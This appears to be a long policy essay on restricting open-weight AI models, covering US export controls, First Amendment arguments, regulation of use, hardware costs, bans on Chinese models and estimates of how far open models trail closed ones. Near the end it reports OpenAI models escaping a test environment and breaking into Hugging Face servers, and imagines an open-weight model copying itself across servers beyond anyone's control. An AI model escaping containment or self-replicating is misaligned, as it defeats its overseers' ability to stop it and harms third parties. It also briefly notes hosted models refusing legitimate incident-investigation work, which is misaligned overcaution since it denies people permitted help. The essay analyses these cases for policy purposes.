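Programmers write source code partly for one another to read, and the judges who gave it First Amendment protection relied on that. Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can read them. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) prints a toy model's source code beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not interpret the list of numbers. This difference strengthens the government's case for restricting weights, because it weakens the claim that publishing them expresses ideas. Some releases still have scientific value, since researchers study published weights to learn how models work.

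The size of a large model's weights helps the government's legal case a little. Activists carried PGP abroad in printed volumes, but Kimi K3 is too large for that, so officials would not have to defend a rule that treats a book differently from a disk. The size of the weights does little to slow the spread of copies online.

Hardware matters more, because an ordinary home computer could run the encryption program PGP in the 1990s, but the largest models need servers full of expensive processors, which a government can track and license. This control is weaker when people can rent the servers or when a small model is enough.

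The strongest argument for control is probably the high cost of developing a comparable model independently, since withholding a leading model may deny others its capabilities until competitors catch up. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that if trailing open models can roughly catch up within a few quarters, parts of the AI market are becoming commodities. That argument is about business, but catching up this quickly would also limit what a release ban could achieve.

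Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, whereas a strong AI model can help either a hospital or its attacker find flaws in the hospital's software. This potential for direct harm gives the government a better reason to restrict weights than it had to restrict encryption. The defensive uses weaken the government's case, and Truth on the Market recommends that policymakers preserve a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Businesses that depend on open weights could also press for looser rules, as companies that needed encryption did in the 1990s.

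### The published exclusion

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. An exporter may need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries or customers. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export.

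Published software and information are mostly outside these regulations. Unclassified software or technology counts as published once someone makes it available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Posting it on a public website is enough and requires no prior permission. An American company therefore normally needs no export licence to put a model on Hugging Face for anyone to download, including people in China.

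Under this exclusion, a developer whose model weights are on the control list may need an export licence to send them privately to one foreign customer, but not to give them to the whole world. The exclusion applies only if the weights are truly open to the public. Meta offered its first LLaMA models only to researchers it had approved, so that release probably would not have qualified. It is less clear how the test applies when anyone can download the weights but the licence terms exclude some users, as Meta's do in the European Union.

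BIS can narrow the exclusion by changing its regulations. The regulations still cover some published encryption software, and since 2020 they have also covered certain files for making guns. Posting a file online can require a licence if it is ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to produce a firearm's frame or receiver. This rule is the closest existing model for a control on published weights, because it covers a file that a machine can turn directly into something dangerous.

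A dangerous model is harder to define than a gun part, though. BIS would need a threshold based on computing power or test results, and would have to decide how it applies to modified copies. The 2018 law that authorises the controls also preserves an older exemption for "informational materials", which might limit what BIS could do without Congress.

### ECCN 4E091 and its rescission

The United States came closest to a general export control on weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, dealt mainly with chips, but it also added model weights to the control list under export control classification number (ECCN) 4E091. Its official summary describes the entry as covering "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models".

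The entry applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Training a language model that uses all its weights for every token (a fragment of text) takes roughly six operations per weight for each token in the training data. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion weights, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

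The rule exempted published weights, regardless of how much computation was used to train them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, since there was little point in restricting them when anyone could download something stronger. A foreign company could therefore exempt an American company's closed model from the rule by publishing the weights of a stronger one.

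Under BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule*, US law could apply to weights produced outside the United States if they met the definition in 4E091 and came from a foreign facility that used certain controlled equipment, such as advanced chips. This was an ambitious claim of jurisdiction over foreign companies, but it did not cover weights they had published.

Most of the rule never had practical effect. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg told exporters they would have to comply with most of it from 15 May 2025, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The rule remained on the books for another eighteen months, and according to the law firm Pillsbury, companies had to weigh the risks and decide for themselves whether to comply.

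The rescission was part of a new rule, mainly about remote access to advanced chips, that BIS (2026) announced on 15 November 2026. The rule was published and took effect on 19 November (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The public has 60 days to comment.

*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) lists four main changes: controls on data centres, licences for chips going to five more countries, tighter rules for chip factories, and the rescission of the Diffusion Rule. The rescission should also remove ECCN 4E091, the control on model weights, because the Diffusion Rule created it. None of the other changes replaces that control, and the exclusion for published material remains.

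The government can still send a company an individual letter requiring a licence, as it did to Anthropic over Fable 5. Such a letter probably could not stop a company from publishing its weights, since the exclusion does not require prior approval. BIS might also lack the authority to go further. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law supports all of the new chip rule, because a bill that would have extended BIS's powers over remote access has not passed. A ban on publishing weights would probably face a similar challenge.

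### Whether weights are speech

How strong a justification the government needs depends on what it is restricting. If a rule restricts speech because of its content, courts usually apply strict scrutiny, which requires the rule to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. If a rule regulates what something does and limits speech only incidentally, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny. The rule must then serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden speech much more than necessary. If publishing weights is not speech, the government needs little more than a rational reason.

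Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that there is no general First Amendment right to distribute weights. In his view, code is speech only when people use it mainly to communicate with one another, and weights mostly control what a computer does. Being able to learn from weights does not make them speech, because people can learn from almost any object. He borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who noted that handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech.

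Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights are scientific data, which may have some protection. He replies that people use weights mainly to run models and seldom to describe the world. He allows exceptions, such as publishing weights to protest AI regulation. A restriction might also violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model at all, but in 2024 he thought this would seldom happen, because most people used closed models or reached models through the cloud. That reasoning is weaker now that many businesses run open-weight models themselves and the government has shown, with Fable 5, that it can interrupt access to a closed model.

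Peter Salib, Doni Bloomfield and Rozenshtein applied the same reasoning to California's SB 1047 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. The bill, which the governor later vetoed, would have required developers of the most powerful models either to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions that were probably incompatible with an open release. They argued that the bill restricted weights because of what the weights could do, so courts should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. They compared it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is valid even if it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. They also argued that a regulator that rejected every safety certification without reading it would fail even this lenient level of scrutiny.

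Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. He starts from the premise that a language model's weights are an encoded collection of speech that the developer has selected and arranged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated compiling other people's speech as expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms. Paradis sees no good reason to treat a developer's choice of training text differently. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give different answers from one trained on MSNBC, and he compares this difference to an editor's point of view.

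Paradis also argues that speech doesn't have to be readable in its stored form to be protected. Nobody can read the pits on a CD, but the music is protected. However, a CD reproduces a recording that somebody chose, while a language model can produce endless text that nobody chose, including contradictory statements. This difference weakens the comparison. Paradis acknowledges it but doubts that it matters under current law.

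His argument seems strongest against a law that targets a model's opinions, as Chinese rules do. It seems weaker against a limit on releasing models that can carry out cyberattacks, which would apply regardless of the news sources in the training data. It also covers only language models. A model trained on protein structures would get no more protection than other scientific data, so some biological tools might be easier to regulate than chatbots.

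Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, defends a right to a model's answers instead. He bases it partly on the developer's editorial choices and partly on Americans' right to receive ideas whatever their source. The second argument applies even if no one expressed an idea through the weights. But a right to a model's answers does not necessarily include a right to download the model if people can get similar answers through a website.

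### Licensing and prior restraint

A requirement to get government permission before release could also be challenged as a prior restraint on speech, which courts view with particular suspicion. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, treats it as unclear whether weights are speech and proposes that any licensing system for them include First Amendment protections either way. The system would then not depend entirely on how a court answers that question.

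*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) describes the procedural safeguards that a licensing scheme for speech usually needs. The licensing authority must have clear standards and decide promptly, applicants must be able to go to court, and the government must carry the burden of justifying a refusal. The *Bernstein* panel rejected the encryption controls largely because they lacked such safeguards. A licensing scheme that takes no account of content and regulates only the time, place or manner of speech does not need all of them.

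Mark wrote the paper under the supervision of Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which describes it as a starting point on a subject outside its usual expertise. He thinks the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write and discuss them. He thinks weights probably have less protection because they are closer to machine-readable object code. Paradis takes almost the opposite view, regarding algorithms as instructions and language-model weights as speech.

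Mark nevertheless warns that courts could treat limits on open release as a prior restraint. They might also find that a safety test regulates content, because a tester has to read what a model writes to learn whether it will explain, for example, how to make a pathogen. Strict scrutiny could then apply, but Mark does not think this would necessarily defeat the rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. Mark argues that an open release could similarly add to the resources of dangerous groups. The comparison is imperfect because the law in *Holder* concerned help given to known groups, while a developer publishes weights to everyone.

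Courts have also upheld several restrictions on software without denying that code can be speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court accepted that a program for decoding DVDs was partly expressive but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did. In 2008, an engineer charged with illegally exporting nuclear-reactor simulation software argued that code is speech, but a trial court refused to dismiss the charges. These decisions suggest that the government could defend a carefully written limit on weights even if weights had some protection as speech.

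Limits on what agencies may do without Congress could be a more immediate obstacle. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to settle a question of major economic or political importance. Since 2024, courts have also stopped deferring to agencies' readings of the laws they administer. Mark concludes that no existing agency has the power to restrict open release generally and that Congress would have to grant it.

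Even with that power, an agency might be too slow. Mark lists up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, usually 30 to 60 days for public comment, and up to another 90 days for review of the final version. Together these could take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time to draft the rule and answer the comments. That is longer than Hugging Face's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, so a fixed threshold could be out of date before it took effect.

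Export controls are faster because Congress exempted them from most of these steps, so the November 2026 rule could take effect before the public had commented. Congress also exempted them from most ordinary judicial review. People can still bring constitutional claims, but the lack of ordinary review would be a serious weakness in the controls if judges decided that publishing weights is speech.

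### What a lawful restriction could achieve

A valid US restriction would bind American developers and hosts, but not Moonshot in Beijing or Mistral in Paris. The Diffusion Rule claimed jurisdiction over weights made abroad but exempted published models. Even without that exemption, it would not have bound these foreign companies.

The restriction would therefore matter most for an American model well ahead of every open-weight model, because it could delay public access until foreign developers caught up. The leading American developers already keep such models closed, so the law would mainly prevent them from later deciding to release the weights.

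Restricting American models that are no better than Chinese ones would mostly send users to the Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites independent tests in which Chinese open-weight models were far easier to manipulate than American ones. It proposes protecting American developers from antitrust law when they cooperate on security, if they regularly publish capable models that have passed independent risk tests.

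Foreign models could also make the restriction harder to defend in court. Under *Junger*, the government must show that a rule on protected code would reduce the harm directly and materially, which is difficult when anyone can download an equally capable foreign model. The government could cite *Karn*, in which the trial judge refused to consider whether the same encryption was available abroad. A restriction would be easier to defend if it applied only to models that had shown a dangerous ability no published model could match.

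Publication elsewhere can quickly defeat a court order against publishing, as an older case shows. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. While the case was on appeal, a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court never ruled on whether the order was valid.

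Congress might also try to keep Americans from downloading foreign weights, which would raise the question of listeners' rights more directly. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the post office deliver communist propaganda from abroad only to people who asked for it, because having to ask burdened their right to receive it. The government could reply that weights are tools, and that it objects to what people can do with them rather than to any ideas they express.

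## Regulating the use of models instead of their release

A government that cannot stop a foreign company from publishing a model can still regulate what people in its territory do with it. France cannot control what Moonshot publishes in Beijing, but French law determines whether a Paris hospital may use Kimi K3 to read patients' scans, and it sets the punishment for a Parisian who uses the model to break into the hospital's network. On this view, the most permissive country's release rule determines only which weights people can get, and every country keeps its power to regulate how people there use them.

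### Buytaert and the Atlantic Council

Dries Buytaert, the founder of Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the decisions it controls. The developer decides how to train and test a model and whether to publish it. The company that builds a product decides what data the model can reach and which actions need a person's approval. For example, a database command that a model writes runs only if the people who set up the product and the database have allowed it. Users would answer for deliberate misuse.

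Buytaert once wanted something like the US Food and Drug Administration for software. He dropped the idea because that agency approves a drug for particular uses, while people use a general-purpose model for almost anything. He now prefers a comparison with cars. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers must pass a test, and in many American states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts someone. The comparison works well within one country, where the bar, the driver and the victim are usually all subject to the same law, but a person with a copy of a model can harm people on another continent.

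In a related argument for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, JP Schnapper-Casteras says regulators and prosecutors should focus on "conduct, not code". He is a lawyer at a venture-capital firm that invests in AI. Under his approach, the US government could prosecute companies that use fraudulent accounts to copy American models, restrict those companies' access to chips, and decline to buy Chinese models itself, while leaving private companies free to run Chinese models. He also asks how a general ban would treat a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a modified copy on a server in Europe. His argument is mainly about competition with China, and he does not discuss how to stop someone abroad from misusing a model.

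### What a government can regulate at home

Governments can require companies that deploy a model, whoever made it, to test it, have humans approve risky actions, report accidents and compensate victims. Criminal law already covers much deliberate misuse, since hacking and fraud are crimes whatever tools the offender uses. A government can also refuse to buy certain models, which needs little new law because any customer can do the same.

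Banning private use of a named foreign model is harder, at least in the United States. ChinaTechNews.com's *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List. As Truth on the Market points out, the list restricts exports to a company and does not stop Americans from downloading what the company gives away. The ChinaTechNews.com article's claim that listing the laboratories would effectively block American access to their technology is therefore doubtful for open weights. The president's emergency economic powers are another possible basis for a ban, but they do not cover informational materials, and courts relied on that exemption when they blocked parts of the 2020 restrictions on TikTok.

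Governments can also regulate the cloud companies that run large models or rent out the machines to run them. A company that serves a model through an API can see its customers' requests, accounts and payments. One that only rents out processors knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but usually not what they ask the model to do. A law could require both kinds of company to verify customers' identities.

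The US rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips shows that such duties can extend abroad. According to VOA, some overseas data centres that already serve Chinese companies must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. The aim is to limit the training of new Chinese models, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026). The rule does not require cloud companies to check what ordinary customers do with published models.

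### The hardware for a trillion-weight model

Duties on cloud companies are useful only if the people who misuse a model need a cloud company to run it. A trillion weights stored at four bits each take up 500 gigabytes, and running the model requires additional memory. vLLM's *Kimi K2 Thinking*, a guide to running an earlier Moonshot model of that size, lists eight Nvidia H200 or H20 processors. At an illustrative price of $30,000 per H200, eight would cost $240,000.

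Renting is much cheaper, even for Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large. Hyperstack, a cloud company, ran K3 on 32 older H100 processors at $64 an hour. In November 2026 Spheron (2026) advertised eight newer B300 processors, enough to hold the model, at a "spot" price of $53.92 an hour, the cheaper rate for machines the provider can take back at short notice. A hundred hours at that price would cost about $5,400.

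Someone who wants to avoid cloud companies can use desktop computers. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* describes four Apple computers that together ran Kimi K2 Thinking at about 25 tokens per second. They drew less than 450 watts, so an electricity bill would not reveal what their owner was doing. MindStudio describes a similar cluster for K3, with computers that cost around $16,000 each. The cluster produced fewer than 15 tokens per second and took about four hours to build a web application, compared with 15 minutes for a cloud service using other models.

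There are even cheaper methods. Willison (2026) relayed a report that someone had run the trillion-weight Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 96 gigabytes of memory. The laptop read the experts it needed from disk for each token, which saves memory but is slower. Pinggy's *Self-Hosting LLMs on the 512GB M5 Ultra Mac Studio* (2026) calculates that one new desktop can hold a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which has about three-quarters of a trillion weights.

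Slow hardware limits AI-assisted hacking. Researchers estimated that a Chinese-linked group used about 1.4 billion input tokens in a single intrusion attempt in October, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools*. MindStudio's cluster reads about 238 tokens per second, so reading that many would take 68 days. It would probably take less time in practice, because much of the input repeats earlier text and software can store the results instead of processing it again. Even so, a lone attacker at home could make few attempts with a model this large.

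Most individuals therefore lack the hardware to run the largest models privately at a useful speed, but firms, intelligence services and well-funded criminal gangs can obtain it. Anyone can also rent machines from a provider that doesn't ask questions, and smaller models don't need such equipment.

### Restrictions on Chinese models up to December 2026

Most early restrictions on DeepSeek concerned government devices or the company's own app. The Pentagon's information systems agency began blocking access on 28 January 2025, and the Navy, NASA, the Commerce Department and states including Texas and Virginia imposed their own bans, according to NDTV Profit's *US Bars China's DeepSeek From Federal Contracts, Orders Removal From Agency Systems*. Three South Korean ministries blocked it on their computers that February. Italy's privacy regulator also acted against the service offered to the public,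 and the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app for about two months. None of these measures affected the weights, which people in Italy and South Korea could still download and run without sending data to China.

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley went much further by introducing a bill to ban imports of AI technology developed in China, with penalties of up to 20 years in prison. Read literally, the bill would have made downloading DeepSeek's weights a crime, but Congress did not pass it.

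The idea of a ban returned in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios reported on 20 July that officials were considering cybersecurity warnings, regulatory pressure and limits on government purchases, which might discourage companies from using Chinese models without prohibiting them. Two days later, the start-up investor Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies published a letter against restrictions. It cited a survey in which nearly half of the founders who responded used open-weight models in their products. Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and others signed another letter that week.

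By then the White House preferred banning specific models to a general ban, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. The newspaper also reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese models, although OpenAI later signed an open letter against regulating open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied supporting a ban and called for mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Anthropic and OpenAI both lose customers to cheaper Chinese models, while many of the letter's supporters make money from open models.

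The government did adopt one targeted ban that month, though the public learned of it only in October. On 24 July the Secretary of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on them. The order exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI Products*. BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* reports that Congress had already restricted DeepSeek on intelligence systems in December 2025. Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek's products, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

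The department's main reasons were that DeepSeek stores users' data in China and that its iPhone app has security flaws. Neither reason applies to an agency that runs the weights on its own servers. The department also warned of biased or harmful answers, which would remain a problem even then.

Other proposals would cover more developers. In October two members of the House introduced the China FIREWALL Act, which would ban federal use of AI models from "foreign entities of concern" and of software built on those models. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models from ten named Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, explains that the bar would also cover models substantially derived from theirs by fine-tuning, distillation, compression or merging.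 Zhou thinks such rules may lead companies that serve the government to rely less on Chinese models.

In November, Reuters reported that US officials were discussing whether to make companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models, though it was unclear whether the idea had much support (The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*). On 20 November, the chairmen of two House committees recommended removing Chinese models from all federal systems and contract work, and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power grids. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* summarises their twelve proposals.

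As of early December 2026, no federal law prevents an American company or individual from downloading and running a Chinese open-weight model. Congress has not released the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, reports that negotiators have agreed to add three measures on chips and chip-making equipment, but whether the final bill will keep the Senate's clause on Chinese models is not public. Democrats won both houses of the next Congress in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find that voters wanted action on AI but that its form is still unclear.

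### A company at home

Laws on the use of models work best against companies with an address, customers and something to lose. Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen to answer customers' questions, and the makers of the programming tool Cursor built their own model on a version of Kimi. The American government had no say in the release of either model, but when the two House committees asked Airbnb, Cursor's maker and the delivery company DoorDash how they used Chinese models, all three supplied information.

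A law could require precautions like DoorDash's. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company treats the model's answers and proposed actions as untrusted, checks the files against known hashes, and accepts only secure file formats. If an American company skipped such steps and harmed its customers, a regulator could fine it or order it to stop using the model. The objection is correct here, because the rules that matter are those of the place where the company does business.

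Regulating use is difficult because governments cannot easily find out who uses which models. Uren cites figures from OpenRouter showing that 60% of American requests in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese, but such figures leave out companies that run models on their own machines. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partner committee warn that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Reuters found in September that even a federal website for searching proposed regulations used an Alibaba model. A disclosure law would help with honest companies, and a government can use its own powers to investigate the others.

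### A hidden offender at home

Police can use ordinary criminal law against people who misuse AI models, even when those people try to hide. In October 2026, South Korean police announced the arrest of seven suspects accused of hacking about 90 organisations in Korea with the help of generative AI and stealing 8.2 million records. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* does not name the models involved. The police did not need a law about any particular model, because hacking and extortion were already crimes.

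The police began investigating in June, after a victim complained, and had caught all seven by mid-October. By then the hacking had gone on for about thirteen months. The alleged ringleader, who had taught himself from blogs and videos, reportedly began to use AI heavily in August, so the operation grew during the investigation.

The suspects also had to expose themselves to make money, by sending threats to 38 organisations and recruiting people through Telegram to phone the victims' employees. Someone who uses a model to make a pathogen need not contact anyone, and an arrest afterwards would not stop an epidemic. Buytaert allows for this by accepting a block on release when rules on use could not prevent a catastrophe in time. The cost of hardware would not necessarily have stopped a group like this one, since the $272,000 it demanded would have paid for four of MindStudio's clusters.

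### An attacker abroad

A few weeks before the police announced those arrests, attacks on South Korean banks raised a harder problem. Park (2026) reports in *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* that within days the attacks had hit seven financial firms and exposed information on more than 67,000 people. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used ARTEX, a Chinese program that automatically searches for weaknesses, with the open-weight models DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. The attacker also used Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, according to *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026).

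CrowdStrike thinks the suspect may be a 26-year-old in Guangdong, China. It found personal details while examining the attacker's sessions with an AI programming tool (The Straits Times, *Suspect behind South Korea bank hacks may be 26-year-old in China*, 2026). If that is right, Korean police cannot arrest him, even though Korean law forbids what he did. China does not extradite its own citizens, so he would face trial only if the Chinese authorities prosecuted him or he travelled abroad.

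The Chinese authorities might well prosecute a thief, since hacking is a crime in China too. They are less likely to act against hackers who serve the state. CrowdStrike says that a China-linked group it calls Vapor Panda used ARTEX, mainly with DeepSeek, against more than 200 organisations around the world between 17 and 29 October. The group may have run the model on its own machines, in which case no cloud company could have cut it off. The victims' countries' rules on using DeepSeek made no difference to these attacks.

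### A system that nobody controls

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers, using software flaws that nobody had yet repaired. No human attacker chose the target, but OpenAI was running the models, so it could shut them down and the authorities knew whom to question. Hugging Face investigated the break-in with a Chinese open-weight model because hosted models had refused the work, according to the Atlantic Council.

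Suppose instead that someone gives an open-weight model the tools to act by itself and then loses track of it, and that it keeps copying itself to servers in several countries. Under Buytaert's principle, whoever set it up is still responsible. But punishing that person, even if police could find them, would not stop the system, and the threat of punishment does not deter software. The authorities would have to find and switch off every server. For servers abroad, they would need help from foreign police or cloud companies, and the system could keep running if even one host ignored their requests.

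A very large model would struggle to keep running this way. One copy of Kimi K3 would cost about $39,000 a month at Spheron's price, and a cloud company would notice an unpaid bill. A smaller model could run unnoticed on ordinary stolen or rented machines, though it would presumably be less capable.

### Whether the laxest country also decides about use

These cases suggest one reply to the objection, that laws on use are also weaker in some countries than in others. A country that tolerates hackers gives them a base from which to attack people everywhere else. Strict laws in the victim's country protect people from local offenders and careless companies, but protection from foreign attackers depends partly on police in the country that tolerates them.

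The counter-reply is that a victim's country can still deter, trace or block an attacker abroad, whereas it cannot undo a release. The United States has indicted Chinese hackers for years and few have stood trial, but in July 2025 Italian police arrested one suspect, Xu Zewei, in Milan on an American warrant. Tracing can be fast when an attacker is careless, as CrowdStrike's work on the bank attacks shows, but it is often inconclusive. South Korea's financial regulator warned that attackers may route their traffic through other countries, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korean IP addresses linked to 4.4 million attempts*. The use of a Chinese model also doesn't show that an attacker is Chinese, since anyone can download one.

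Organisations can block an attack without knowing who is behind it. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers says they can still detect and stop AI-assisted attacks if they monitor their systems around the clock. The time they have to prepare depends partly on when a model's weights become public.

Strict laws on the use of models are worthwhile even if one country has none, because each country's enforcement reduces the total number of attackers. If each of ten countries has 100 people who would misuse a model, and nine countries stop 90% of theirs while the tenth stops nobody, 190 of the 1,000 attackers remain. If nine of ten countries capable of releasing the model forbid its release and the tenth allows it, all 1,000 can still get the weights. In practice, the gain from laws on use would be smaller, because some attackers would move to the tenth country or hire people there.

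As with takedowns, that reduction helps against fraud and ordinary hacking but much less against a catastrophe that one person could cause. If each attacker had a 1% chance of causing one, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 99.99% with 1,000 attackers and 85% with 190. It would fall below 10% only if no more than ten attackers remained across all ten countries.

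## How much a release adds to existing risk and defence

Open-weight models trail closed ones by some months. One objection to the permissive-country argument is that a release therefore gives attackers little they could not already get from a paid service, and that defenders have had those months to prepare. If so, it matters much less that one country can make a model available worldwide.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

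The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. For example, a model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost no risk, because library books explain it too. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a broad consensus had emerged since May 2024 that people should judge openness by its marginal risk.

How much a release adds to existing risk and defence depends on what it is compared with. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 by having it attack "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. They estimate that the 32-step attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average,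 compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier, and 28.5 for the strongest American closed models.

K3 added a good deal compared with GLM-5.2, but seems to have added nothing compared with the closed models. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' external safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot do. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. A fairer baseline would be what a criminal can get from a closed model with its filters and account checks working, though this is harder to measure.

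Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that it is often difficult to establish a shared baseline. In OpenAI's pre-release tests, which the paper also describes, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biology knowledge relevant to making a weapon, and other open-weight models did about as well. The marginal risk therefore looked small against either baseline. But the best models were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so gpt-oss could add little to what existing models offered and still be highly capable.

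Small additions can also accumulate over successive releases, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out. Suppose a regulator allows any release that makes attackers at most 10% more effective than the last open-weight model did. After ten such releases, attackers could be about 2.6 times as effective, even though every release passed the test. The regulator could prevent this by fixing the baseline at a certain date or setting an absolute limit.

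A moving baseline also lets the most permissive country influence other countries' decisions. Once a developer there publishes a stronger model, similar releases everywhere add less risk. A strict country that judges releases by marginal risk may then have to approve a model it would have refused a month earlier.

### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months since 2023, or around 7 points on this index. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) gives an average lag of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026.

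That increase is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6, but Epoch AI gives a range of 148.4 to 159.3. The bottom of that range is below the 150.0 scored by GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, and the top is above the 158.2 scored by GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. The ranking is probably more certain than this suggests, because GPT-5.5's range is skewed upwards in the same way.

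AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The models attempted 70 short tasks, ranging from some that a technically minded beginner could do to others that usually take ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 performed like the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier. AISI also ran each model ten times on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

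AISI summarises these results as a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025. V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than this lag suggests. It fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had come out seven months earlier and was not among the strongest closed models for hacking. AISI treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them.

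The joint assessment of Kimi K3 does not give a lag in months, but it includes ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76%. The most serious attacks let the attacker run any code on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the flaws, while the strongest closed models did so for 20 on average. Two weeks before, CAISI had reported a score of 41% for GPT-5.5, which was then eleven weeks old. K3 therefore probably trailed by more than eleven weeks on this test, although GLM-5.2's score differed by three points between the two reports.

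Later estimates also vary. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's hacking index in October 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind the closed frontier in general ability on 3 December. Older research cited by Casper and colleagues gave a lag of six to twelve months.

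### Why estimates for the same model differ

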